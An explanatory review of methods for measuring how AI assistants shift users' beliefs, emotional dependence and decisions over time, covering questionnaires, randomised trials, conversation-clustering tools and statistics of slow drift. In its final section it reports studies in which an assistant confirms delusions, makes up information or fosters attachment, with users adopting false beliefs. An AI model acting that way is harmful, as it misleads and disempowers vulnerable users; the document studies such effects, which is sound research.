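# Measuring how AI assistants change their users' beliefs and dependence over time

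## What one conversation cannot show and what following a person can

Longitudinal research on AI assistants is the study of how people change while they use systems such as ChatGPT or Copilot over weeks, months or years. Researchers and the companies that run the assistants follow the same people through questionnaires, experiments or stored conversations, and compare each person's later state with the earlier one. They mainly want to know whether regular use changes what people believe or how they make decisions, or makes them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Most safety testing covers a much shorter period, in which a tester sends a model some messages and grades the replies.

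Suppose two users each tell an assistant ten times that they feel low, one in a single evening and the other once a week for ten weeks. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a case like this to argue that the first user may only be curious, while the second may show a riskier pattern. A program that checks one conversation at a time would miss the weekly pattern. If it flags any conversation that mentions low mood, it flags all eleven without showing that ten came from the same person. If it flags only conversations with at least five such remarks, it flags the evening and none of the weekly conversations. Adding up each user's remarks does not help either, since both total ten. To distinguish the two users, an analyst needs to know who made each remark and when.

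OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called "safety summaries", which are short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a later request looks harmless by itself. OpenAI uses them only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and keeps them for a limited time. They do not cover someone whose political views shift over a year or who slowly stops phoning friends.

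### The case for measuring over months

Mitchell and colleagues base a general argument on the ten mentions. Developers test and train models against harms that are visible at one moment, such as a dangerous instruction or a manipulative reply. But some harms may be changes in a person over many exchanges, each of which would look harmless on its own. Older technologies can already change people this way. People who navigate by GPS can lose some of their sense of place, and feeds built for clicks can foster compulsive use. Mitchell and colleagues argue that chatbots carry larger risks of this sort because chatbots adapt to a user, remember that user and encourage people to treat them as human. The argument divides these risks into four kinds.

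| Kind of risk | What it covers | Why it takes time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the assistant; emotional reliance that crowds out human relationships | Bonds strengthen as the assistant remembers more, and social habits shift slowly |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills that people hand over to the assistant; misplaced trust in its answers | Skills fade through lack of practice |
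| Epistemic | Reinforced delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion spread over many sessions; shifting goals and values | Each single shift is too small to stand out |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental-health problems; compulsive use | Escalation shows only in the sequence of conversations |

The paper proposes treating the model as an intervention on a person, much as a medical researcher treats a drug, and measuring the person. That would require measures of how people change, datasets that cover long periods, and training methods that penalize a model for long-run harm. These are proposals for future research. The table lists effects that could build up in users, but the paper offers no new measurements of how often they do.

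*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) sampled 91 papers on emotional-support and companion chatbots from 2019 to 2026 and found none that evaluated outcomes over time. It coded only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed follow-ups reported in the full text, but zero out of 91 leaves little doubt that such evaluations are rare. Short tests also differ in kind from long use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that a ten-minute session gives a person almost no exposure to what is being studied. And if an assistant adapts to its user, two people who started with the same system may be talking to rather different ones after a few hundred exchanges.

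### Three outcomes, four levels

Belief drift is a gradual change in what a person believes over many conversations, each of which moves the belief too little to notice. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the assistant and distress at losing it. A change in decision-making is harder to define. It covers whom a person consults, how many alternatives they weigh, and whether they can still turn a recommendation down. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that counting how often users take the assistant's advice does not measure this change, because a person may accept good advice after careful thought. It also warns against substituting one kind of measure for another. How often an assistant endorses what a user says describes the system, and how often the user asks for advice describes their use. Neither shows whether the user now finds friends less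 satisfying, so somebody has to ask the user.

Analysts can count the same sign per message, conversation, user or cohort. A conversation is a series of messages in one thread, while counting per user covers everything one person has said. A cohort is a group defined at one point, such as everyone who joined in a given month, and then followed.

The measured rate depends on whether one counts messages or users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, but 0.15% of users active in a given week, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The rate among users is five times higher because one such message is enough to count a user, however many other messages they send.

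Even the user figure covers only one week. Suppose the number of users stays constant. If the same people make up the 0.15% every week, then 0.15% of users are affected over a year, all of them continuously. If the 0.15% is an entirely new set of people each week, nearly 8% of users are affected at some point in the year, most of them briefly. The weekly percentage fits both cases, though they are very different problems for a company. No one can tell which is closer to the truth without following users over time.

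### Differences between people and change within one

Psychologists distinguish between-person comparisons, which compare different people at a given time, from within-person comparisons, which compare a person with their own earlier self. The two can give opposite results. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, repeats an example about typists. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more errors when speeding up. It would therefore be a mistake to advise a typist to go faster to improve accuracy based only on the group pattern.

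Comparing heavy and light users of a chatbot has the same problem. Heavy users might be lonelier than light users even if each of them feels somewhat less lonely in the weeks when they use it most. The reverse could also be true. A single survey, however large, cannot show how each person's loneliness changes with their use.

Averages over time can also mislead, because the people in the average change. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Across all users, simple fact look-ups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while research and text generation grew. This happened mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones, not because people learned to do more with the tool. Among about 12,000 users followed individually, habits changed little, and the population-level changes were about three times as large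 as the changes within individuals. The study measured tasks and writing style, so it provides no direct evidence about belief or attachment, but it shows that a company's usage data can show a trend when hardly any user has changed. An average can also stay the same while some users change in one direction and others change in the opposite direction.

### A slow drift, worked through

To see how much following one person can reveal, suppose a user answers the same opinion question every day on a scale from 0 to 100, and their underlying belief moves by 0.2 points a day. Each answer also contains noise from mood, haste or a different reading of the question. This noise has a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 10 points and is independent from day to day.

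One reading shows nothing, because the belief's daily movement is a fiftieth of the measurement noise. By the ninetieth day the belief has moved almost 18 points, but the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 14, so a gap of that size between the first day and the ninetieth could easily be chance.

A straight line fitted through all 90 readings does far better. The uncertainty of its slope, called the standard error, is the noise divided by the square root of a sum: the squared distance of each day from the middle of the period. For n daily readings that sum equals n(n²−1)/12, which gives

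10/√(90(90²−1)/12) ≈ 0.04 points a day.

The true slope of 0.2 is about five times this standard error, and chance alone would almost never produce a slope that large. Duration matters a great deal because later readings add to the count and also lengthen the period over which the slope is estimated. With 30 daily readings, the standard error is 0.21, about as large as the drift, so the drift would probably go undetected after a month.

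The assumption of independent noise is optimistic, because a bad week affects several days in a row. If half of each day's noise carried over to the next, the standard error at 90 days would rise to roughly 0.07. The drift would then be a little under three standard errors, which is still detectable but with much less margin.

If ten such people are among 1,000 users, the other 990 hold steady beliefs, and the noise is again independent, the average slope is 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.0013. That is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Most of the ten drifting users would be easy to see in their own fitted lines, but a rule that flags every slope more than two standard errors from zero would also flag about 45 of the 990 who have not changed. Averages can hide effects in practice too. In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025),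 OpenAI and its partners at the MIT Media Lab reported that a small group accounted for most emotionally expressive use, and that effects on such a group may not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform.

The line shows a trend but not its cause, since an election campaign, a new job or a new partner could produce the same slope as an assistant. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, fitted lines of this sort to the emotional cues in heavy users' conversations, and could not tell whether the rising lines reflected the model's behaviour or events in the users' lives.

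### From trend to cause

The usual obstacle is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical study which finds that people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. The link would arise because richer and better-educated people tend to own more books and get more dental care, not because bookshelves protect teeth.

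If loneliness leads people to use chatbots, a survey would find that users are lonelier than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on them. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found some evidence that lonelier people do turn to chatbots. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and those who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use also predicted more loneliness later, but this link was not significant on a broader measure of social connection. The analyses were exploratory, so they suggest but don't establish that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

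Following people over time can rule out stable traits as the cause of a change. If someone has always been shy, shyness cannot explain why they are lonelier in June than in March. But a divorce in April could explain both the increase in loneliness and why they began talking to a chatbot in May. So even if the chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness, it may not have caused it.

Random assignment deals with both kinds of confounder. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, then shyness, divorce and everything else that nobody thought to record don't influence who ends up in which group. Later differences between the groups can therefore be attributed to the assignment. As Bashir and colleagues stress, random assignment balances the groups only on average. A small trial can still put more of the lonely people in one group by chance, and a larger trial makes a serious imbalance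 less likely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), for example, randomly assigned participants to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games.

A randomised trial can establish the effects only of what it assigns at random. Earlier research that followed individual users had mostly relied on small groups. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies on which much of the current work builds. One was an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, with surveys of users, and the other was a four-week randomised trial that 981 people completed. They paired the studies because platform data record what people do of their own accord, while a trial can isolate the effect of a particular feature. The trial randomly assigned people to text or voice and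 to a type of conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the updated report on the trial, found no significant effects of those assignments. People who used ChatGPT more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so other differences between them and lighter users may explain the result. Since everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, it could not show how they would have fared without it.

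Later studies have the same limit. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised chatbots, participants in every group felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and by similar amounts, according to their own reports. Personalisation therefore cannot explain the rise. Repeated use might explain it, and so might being asked about closeness repeatedly. Separating the two would require a group that answered the questions without using the personalised or the ordinary chatbot.

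## Instruments for measuring dependence, beliefs and decisions repeatedly

Most long studies of chatbots give participants the same questionnaires at the start and the end, and some repeat them every week. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the four-week ChatGPT trial, used four questionnaires that later studies have reused in whole or in part. Two of them, the ULS-8 and the LSNS-6, are much older than ChatGPT and cover a person's social life. The ADS-9 and the PCUS, as chatbot researchers use them, are about the chatbot.

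### Four questionnaires

The ULS-8 is an eight-statement version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate how often each statement, such as lacking companionship or feeling left out, applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Two statements describe a sociable person, so researchers reverse those scores before averaging, and a higher average means more loneliness. The scale measures how people feel about their social contact rather than how much they have, so someone with a busy social life can still score high.

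On the LSNS-6, or Lubben Social Network Scale, respondents report how many relatives, and then how many friends, they are in touch with at least monthly, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. Each of the six answers scores from 0 for nobody to 5 for nine or more people, so totals run from 0 to 30, and higher is better. The steps are coarse enough that a person could go from eight friends to five during a study without any change in score, because both numbers score 4.

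The ADS-9, or Affective Dependence Scale, has nine statements about needing another person. They measure Submission, which means giving way to the other person, and Craving, an urgent need for them. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) tested the scale on 762 people, of whom 212 were emotionally dependent, 272 had other addictions and 278 came from the general population. Chatbot researchers replace the partner in the statements with a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements fit chatbots less well than others. For example, in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked young adults whether they felt an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot distanced itself from them, although chatbots seldom distance themselves from users.

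*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, reworded its items more carefully. Its researchers kept only the craving items from a scale for human relationships, rewrote those that still sounded romantic, and asked five experts to judge them. At least four experts found each item relevant. Their ratings support the wording but don't show whether a rising score means that a teenager is becoming more dependent.

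The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) measures compulsive use and its harms. In Milton and colleagues' version, the statements cover becoming fully absorbed, opening a chatbot unintentionally, losing sleep and putting off necessary work. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026) used 11 statements with five possible answers and found, among 301 adults, that all the statements reflected a single trait. Milton and colleagues offered four possible answers, and Fang and colleagues' report gives the range as 1–5 in one place and 1–4 in another. The range affects comparisons between studies, because an average of 2 is a quarter of the way up a five-point scale and a third of the way up a four-point one.

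Newer questionnaires are written specifically for chatbots. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested five items on 5,855 people and tried to separate emotional dependence from time spent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, used 20 items to cover loss of control, withdrawal, mood changes and harm to other parts of life. Because the second scale counts more things as dependence, a study using it could find a large change where a study using the first finds none.

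### Partings, choices and beliefs

People may not notice that they have become dependent, or may not like to admit it, so researchers also ask about particular moments and watch what people choose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a four-week trial in which about 2,000 British adults talked every weekday to a model made warmer or cooler towards its user. Each Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This is still self-description, but one feeling on one day is easier to report than a general need.

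At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye. They averaged 66 on the sadness question, compared with 36 for those who left at once, so the choice and the rating seem to measure something in common. Some participants surely said goodbye only out of politeness. A separate group who had talked to the model only once gives a rough idea of how many, since their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so the comparison is loose.

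Another sign of dependence is whether people come back when nobody requires it. Attendance in a paid trial is weak evidence of this, because participants return for the money. Records of ordinary use are better, and the number of visits is probably more informative than their length. In Milton and colleagues' survey, how often people used a chatbot correlated at 0.53 with feeling dependent on it, while session length correlated at only 0.17. People can also visit often because the assistant is useful, so visit counts should be combined with another measure.

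Researchers can measure dependence on AI for emotional support by asking people whom they would turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the same 28-day ChatGPT trial as Fang and colleagues, participants say whether they would choose an AI in each of a series of situations and, separately, whether they would choose a human. Asking separately is useful because it can show people adding a chatbot to the friends they already confide in, while a single choice between the two would count any gain for the AI as a loss for friends. But the situations are imaginary, and people do not always do what they predict.

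Decisions are harder to measure, since accepting advice may be sensible. One solution is to have the assistant suggest something impossible, such as a direct train between two towns with no railway, and count how many people accept, since nobody who had checked would. This test is hard to repeat, though, because anyone who spots the trick will be on guard the next time. Kirk and colleagues used a task that is easier to repeat. Once a week, participants discussed with the model whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, so being persuaded cost them real money.

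Researchers usually measure beliefs with repeated ratings. In the same trial, people assigned to political topics rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, heard the model argue for it, and rated their support again. The difference between the two ratings measures how far one conversation moved them. Testing whether the shift lasted requires another rating of the same policy weeks later, but participants picked their topics from a menu of 25, so their later ratings may not cover the same policy.

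Small differences in wording can greatly change survey answers. Kirk and colleagues asked how conscious AI seems in conversation and whether it is actually conscious, and answers to the two questions correlated at only about 0.3. A study that switched from one wording to the other between rounds would record a change of belief in people who had not changed their minds.

Experience sampling avoids relying on memory. Participants answer a few short questions at moments spread through ordinary days, usually on a phone, and report how they feel now instead of summing up a month. Kirk and colleagues used a similar method when they asked people discussing emotional topics to mark their mood on a grid just before and just after each conversation. These ratings record brief improvements in mood that a monthly questionnaire would miss. They don't cover the rest of the day, so they would not show that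 a user felt worse at midnight with the app closed.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but someone with an addiction can want a thing without liking it, as with a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes but feels worse without them.

This suggests that dependence on chatbots may show up as a gap between two measures, even when neither is alarming by itself. Falling satisfaction could mean that users are losing interest, and frequent visits could mean that they are happy. But someone who enjoys the conversations less each week and is more bothered when they end may be becoming dependent, and an analyst can find that person only by tracking both.

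Kirk and colleagues fitted two lines to each participant's answers, one for liking and one for wanting. They measured liking after each conversation, as the average of how engaging and how likeable the person found the model, and wanting each week, as the person's reported sadness at parting from it. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
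| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper treats the 23.0% of people whose liking fell while their wanting rose as showing signs of dependency, but this figure needs careful interpretation. Liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% would fall into this category by chance. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together. The main classification also ignores the size of a change, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in real trouble. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence, and there the warmer models put about one extra person in 23 into this category.

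The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since in a good marriage the early excitement fades while the attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that their participants also felt less understood by the model as the weeks went on, which doesn't usually happen when a friendship deepens.

### What repetition does to the answers

Many people score near the bottom of the dependence scales, which makes change hard to measure. Fang and colleagues found an average of 1.45 on the ADS-9, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Someone who starts at 1 cannot score lower, so a study might miss a benefit. People at the bottom may also differ in ways that the questions are too extreme to detect. For example, someone who would merely be annoyed to lose a chatbot and someone who would not notice would both reject the statement that they could not bear to lose it.

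People may also interpret the same question differently over time, which psychologists call response shift. Suppose someone thinks in March that five requests a day is relying on a chatbot too much, but by June regards twenty as normal. Their agreement with "I rely too much on AI chatbots" may fall while their reliance rises. Asking people in June to rate their March selves again can reveal the shift, but the result depends on how well they remember. Questions about countable things, such as how many decisions they made last week without asking the chatbot, are less affected.

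Circumstances can have the same effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at parting rose by about two points a week on average, but most of the rise came in the last week, when the question changed from being about a break until Monday to being about losing the model for good. The increase may therefore show how people react to an ending more than how their attachment grew, and the same applies to the "wanting" lines in the table above.

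Earlier rounds can influence later ones too. People remember their last answers and try to be consistent, or they start to think about their attachment because they keep being asked about it. Some of this can be checked. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated the chatbot as more competent with each session, whichever version they had, while their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. A general habit of ticking higher numbers would have raised both. The repeated questions may still have raised the ratings of competence, and those of closeness in the same trial. A trial could test for this by randomly assigning some participants to answer only in the final week and comparing them with those who answered every week.

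The last difficulty is deciding when to take the first measurement. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after a week of use. Questions about needing a chatbot make little sense to somebody who has never had one, but waiting a week means that any dependence formed in that time counts as part of the baseline. Kirk and colleagues had the same problem when they asked whether participants saw the model as more of a tool or a friend. By the first Friday, people with the warmer models already leaned further towards "friend", and the difference hardly changed afterwards. Random assignment still lets the researchers attribute that difference to the models, but they did not observe how it developed. A questionnaire given before the first session may not be a clean baseline either, since a third of the participants had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous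 year.

### How much one person must change

If someone scores 1.4 in one month and 1.9 in the next, have they become more dependent? They may have answered in a bad mood, or read a question differently. Psychologists use the reliable change index to judge whether a difference is larger than such errors would normally produce:

(x₂ − x₁) / (SD · √(2(1 − r)))

Here x₁ and x₂ are the person's two scores, and SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. The reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. The typical error in one score is SD·√(1 − r), and the formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. If the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, measurement error alone would produce a change that large less than 5% of the time.

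Fang and colleagues' standard deviation for emotional dependence was 0.73. With an assumed reliability of 0.8, the denominator is 0.73 × √0.4, or about 0.46. The score has to move by 1.96 × 0.46, or about 0.9 points, on a scale that spans only four points. A person would have to raise their answers by nine steps in total, for example by one step on every question. The rise from 1.4 to 1.9 is 0.5 points, well below the 0.9 required.

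The threshold depends on the assumed reliability, r. It falls to about 0.64 points if r is 0.9 and rises to 1.1 if r is 0.7. Researchers should estimate r from people who answered twice over a short interval, because an estimate based on how well the nine answers agree on a single day leaves out the effect of a bad week.

Nobody who starts below about 1.9 can show a reliable fall, because the scale ends before their score can drop by the threshold amount. The average participant started at 1.45, so this instrument could reliably show a typical user getting worse but not getting better.

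Change is much easier to detect in a group than in an individual. If measurement error were the only source of variation, the average change among 981 people would have a standard error of about 0.015 points, so a trial could detect an average shift far too small to detect in any one participant. Researchers can detect smaller changes in individuals by taking more readings: averaging two scores before and two after lowers the individual threshold from 0.9 to about 0.64 points, if the errors are independent.

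### Whether the scales measure dependence

A precise scale is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74 agreed that they felt dependent on it. Yet on every dependence scale, both those 74 and the other 216 scored on the "disagree" side overall.

Their own accounts suggest why. They described using chatbots constantly, for everything and to save effort, and relying on them to do schoolwork, make decisions and calm them down. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for something like companionship. A questionnaire about craving a partner was therefore likely to miss other kinds of dependence, such as being unable to start an essay alone.

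The study does not invalidate the scales, however. The researchers removed overlapping items from the original questionnaires and changed some of the answer formats. To keep the wording neutral, they also told participants that people can be "dependent" on glasses, and some of the 74 may have meant dependence only in that sense. People who felt more dependent also tended to agree more, or at least disagree less firmly, with several individual statements, such as always needing chatbots to be available (correlations of 0.39 to 0.50). The scales may rank people roughly in the right order but set the cutoff for "dependent" in the wrong place.

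*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. None of the studies established attachment or addiction under the review's strict definitions. In attachment theory, a person attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when separated. Addiction requires loss of control, with the habit crowding out other parts of life or continuing despite real harm. The set of studies was not exhaustive, and the records of the original search no longer exist, so the review may have missed better evidence. But its criticism of loose labels is fair. Even Kirk and colleagues' weekly questions, which are more detailed than most, cover distress at parting and turning to the AI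 with problems, but not whether the AI gives anyone the confidence to explore.

The scales are still useful. Because every group in a trial answers the same imperfect questions, the trial can detect whether one version of a chatbot raises scores more than another, even if researchers have not settled on a name for what the scale measures. Shared questionnaires also let researchers compare studies. And a person who says they could not bear to lose a chatbot deserves attention whether or not "addiction" is the right word. But the scales cannot establish what percentage of users are addicted, because that depends on a cut-off score that nobody has justified for chatbots.

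### Scoring the same things from text

Few users will fill in a questionnaire every week for a year, but many write to an assistant every day, so a language model could estimate their questionnaire scores from their conversations. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a useful starting point, but warn that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that hold in one setting. The model might detect emotional vocabulary but miss the need behind it, or measure only one part of dependence.

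*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work it takes to label transcripts carefully for emotional overreliance. The researchers used conversations that users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study. They removed 41 transcripts of pure role-play, because a fictional character's despair is little evidence of how the user feels, which left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. They defined 14 visible behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, rather than asking for one overall score, and kept these separate from signs of actual harm. Five people labelled the transcripts, and the researchers then tested open language models against the human labels.

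The models did satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours in at least one set-up. This is a generous standard, because the best of several set-ups may owe some of its success to luck and needs testing on new conversations. Some behaviours also appeared in only a few users, so a model may have learned how those users write. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%, so treating the behaviours as a diagnosis of harm would be wrong most of the time.

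Agreement with human readers is not enough to show that a text score measures emotional dependence, because the readers also see only the text. Researchers must also compare the score with what the same users report in a questionnaire, and check that it does not simply measure how much people write. If a program wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, independently of one another, a user who sends 10 harmless messages has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. A user who sends 300 has a 95% chance, so heavy users would look dependent even if none of them were.

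Using the text score to track change over time requires another test, of whether it rises when a person's questionnaire score does. Nguyen and colleagues' data could hardly support this test, because only 63 of the donors had usable dates on their messages, and half of those histories covered about two and a half hours or less. The program must also stay the same throughout. If a company updates the labelling model halfway through the year, every user's score may jump in the same week for reasons unrelated to the assistant they talk to.

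## What conversation-clustering tools reveal and what they discard

An AI company stores far more conversations than its staff could read, and most users would not want staff to read them. Conversation clustering addresses both problems. A language model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of the groups. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the method, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the original tool. Some of the largest studies of how people rely on an assistant have used Clio or its successors, but these studies count conversations, so they are poorly suited to detecting change in a person.

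### From conversations to named groups

Clio starts with a random sample. Analysts can sample conversations directly, which gives each the same chance of selection, or sample individual replies and keep the conversations they came from, which makes long conversations more likely to be selected. If people confide more in long conversations, analysts will find more confiding with the second method, even in the same traffic.

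A model then answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. For open-ended facets, the model writes a summary of at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns. Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they would help people running coordinated abuse work out how much of it would escape notice.

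To name a group, a stronger model reads 50 summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then describes what sets the group apart. The model also gathers narrow groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Clio applies privacy checks at several stages. The model omits private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a group. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few distinct accounts, so one person with many conversations cannot form a group alone. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations,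 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

### What the accuracy tests cover

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on invented conversations about harmful subjects, probably in part because the model that wrote them was evasive. Staff who checked real results by hand judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there.

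These are good results for finding topics, but finding a change is harder, even within one conversation. Most often, the summaries went wrong by leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several subjects. If someone starts with a cover letter and ends up asking whether to leave their marriage, the summary may mention only one of the two and so miss the shift between them.

Anthropic's current tool, Anthropic Insights, keeps the same basic design. According to Anthropic's account of a 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions written by researchers, and the tool groups the open-ended answers by similarity. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used it on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Anthropic's *enabling independent research*. Captain Compliance's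 *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the teams received no user identifiers, so they could not have linked conversations from the same person.

### Mood within a conversation

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used Clio to study emotional use. It started with about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025, excluded requests for written content such as blog posts and stories, and then kept the 131,484 conversations in which people sought things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company from Claude. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

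To track mood, a model rated the tone of each user's first three and last three messages on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The researchers included only conversations with at least six user messages. On average, tone rose slightly in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice. "No change" was the most common result and large swings were rare, so the average did not hide a large group of users whose tone fell sharply.

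This is mildly reassuring about single conversations. But the researchers told the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed, so a user who wrote of feeling peaceful about death would count as positive. Anthropic also notes that people may open with a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language, which would raise the score even if they felt no better.

A user's tone can also rise within each conversation while declining over months. Suppose it goes from 0 to 0.2 during a conversation in the first week, and from −0.5 to −0.3 during one in the tenth. Both conversations show a gain of 0.2, but the user starts and finishes the later conversation 0.5 lower.

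The sample could hardly have shown such a decline. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any category. Anthropic reasonably cites this as evidence that a few heavy users did not drive the results. But it also means that at most 15% of the users in a category appeared there more than once, so there was almost no opportunity to compare one person's conversations with each other. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no longitudinal data, did no user-level analysis and therefore had difficulty studying emotional dependency.

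In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, although the user had not come for that. Clio may have missed similar shifts that happened across separate conversations. If the shift took place over 20 conversations, Clio would put the early ones under coaching and the late ones under companionship, without linking them.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

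*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence more directly. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who asks Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person has handed over a moral judgement, even if the answer matches their own values.

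The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of disempowerment potential and for four "amplifying factors", which may make disempowerment more likely but are not harmful in themselves. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* gives these rates of severe cases:

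| What the model rated | Severe cases | What "severe" means |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | 1 in 300 | The user is in acute crisis |
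| Attachment (amplifying factor) | 1 in 1,200 | The user's identity is bound up with the AI |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot function without the AI |
| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | 1 in 3,900 | The user submits to the AI as a supreme authority |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how much people use Claude for programming. If programming use doubled, the overall rate would fall even if personal conversations were no safer.

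Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message have no reason to return to the conversation and tell Claude.

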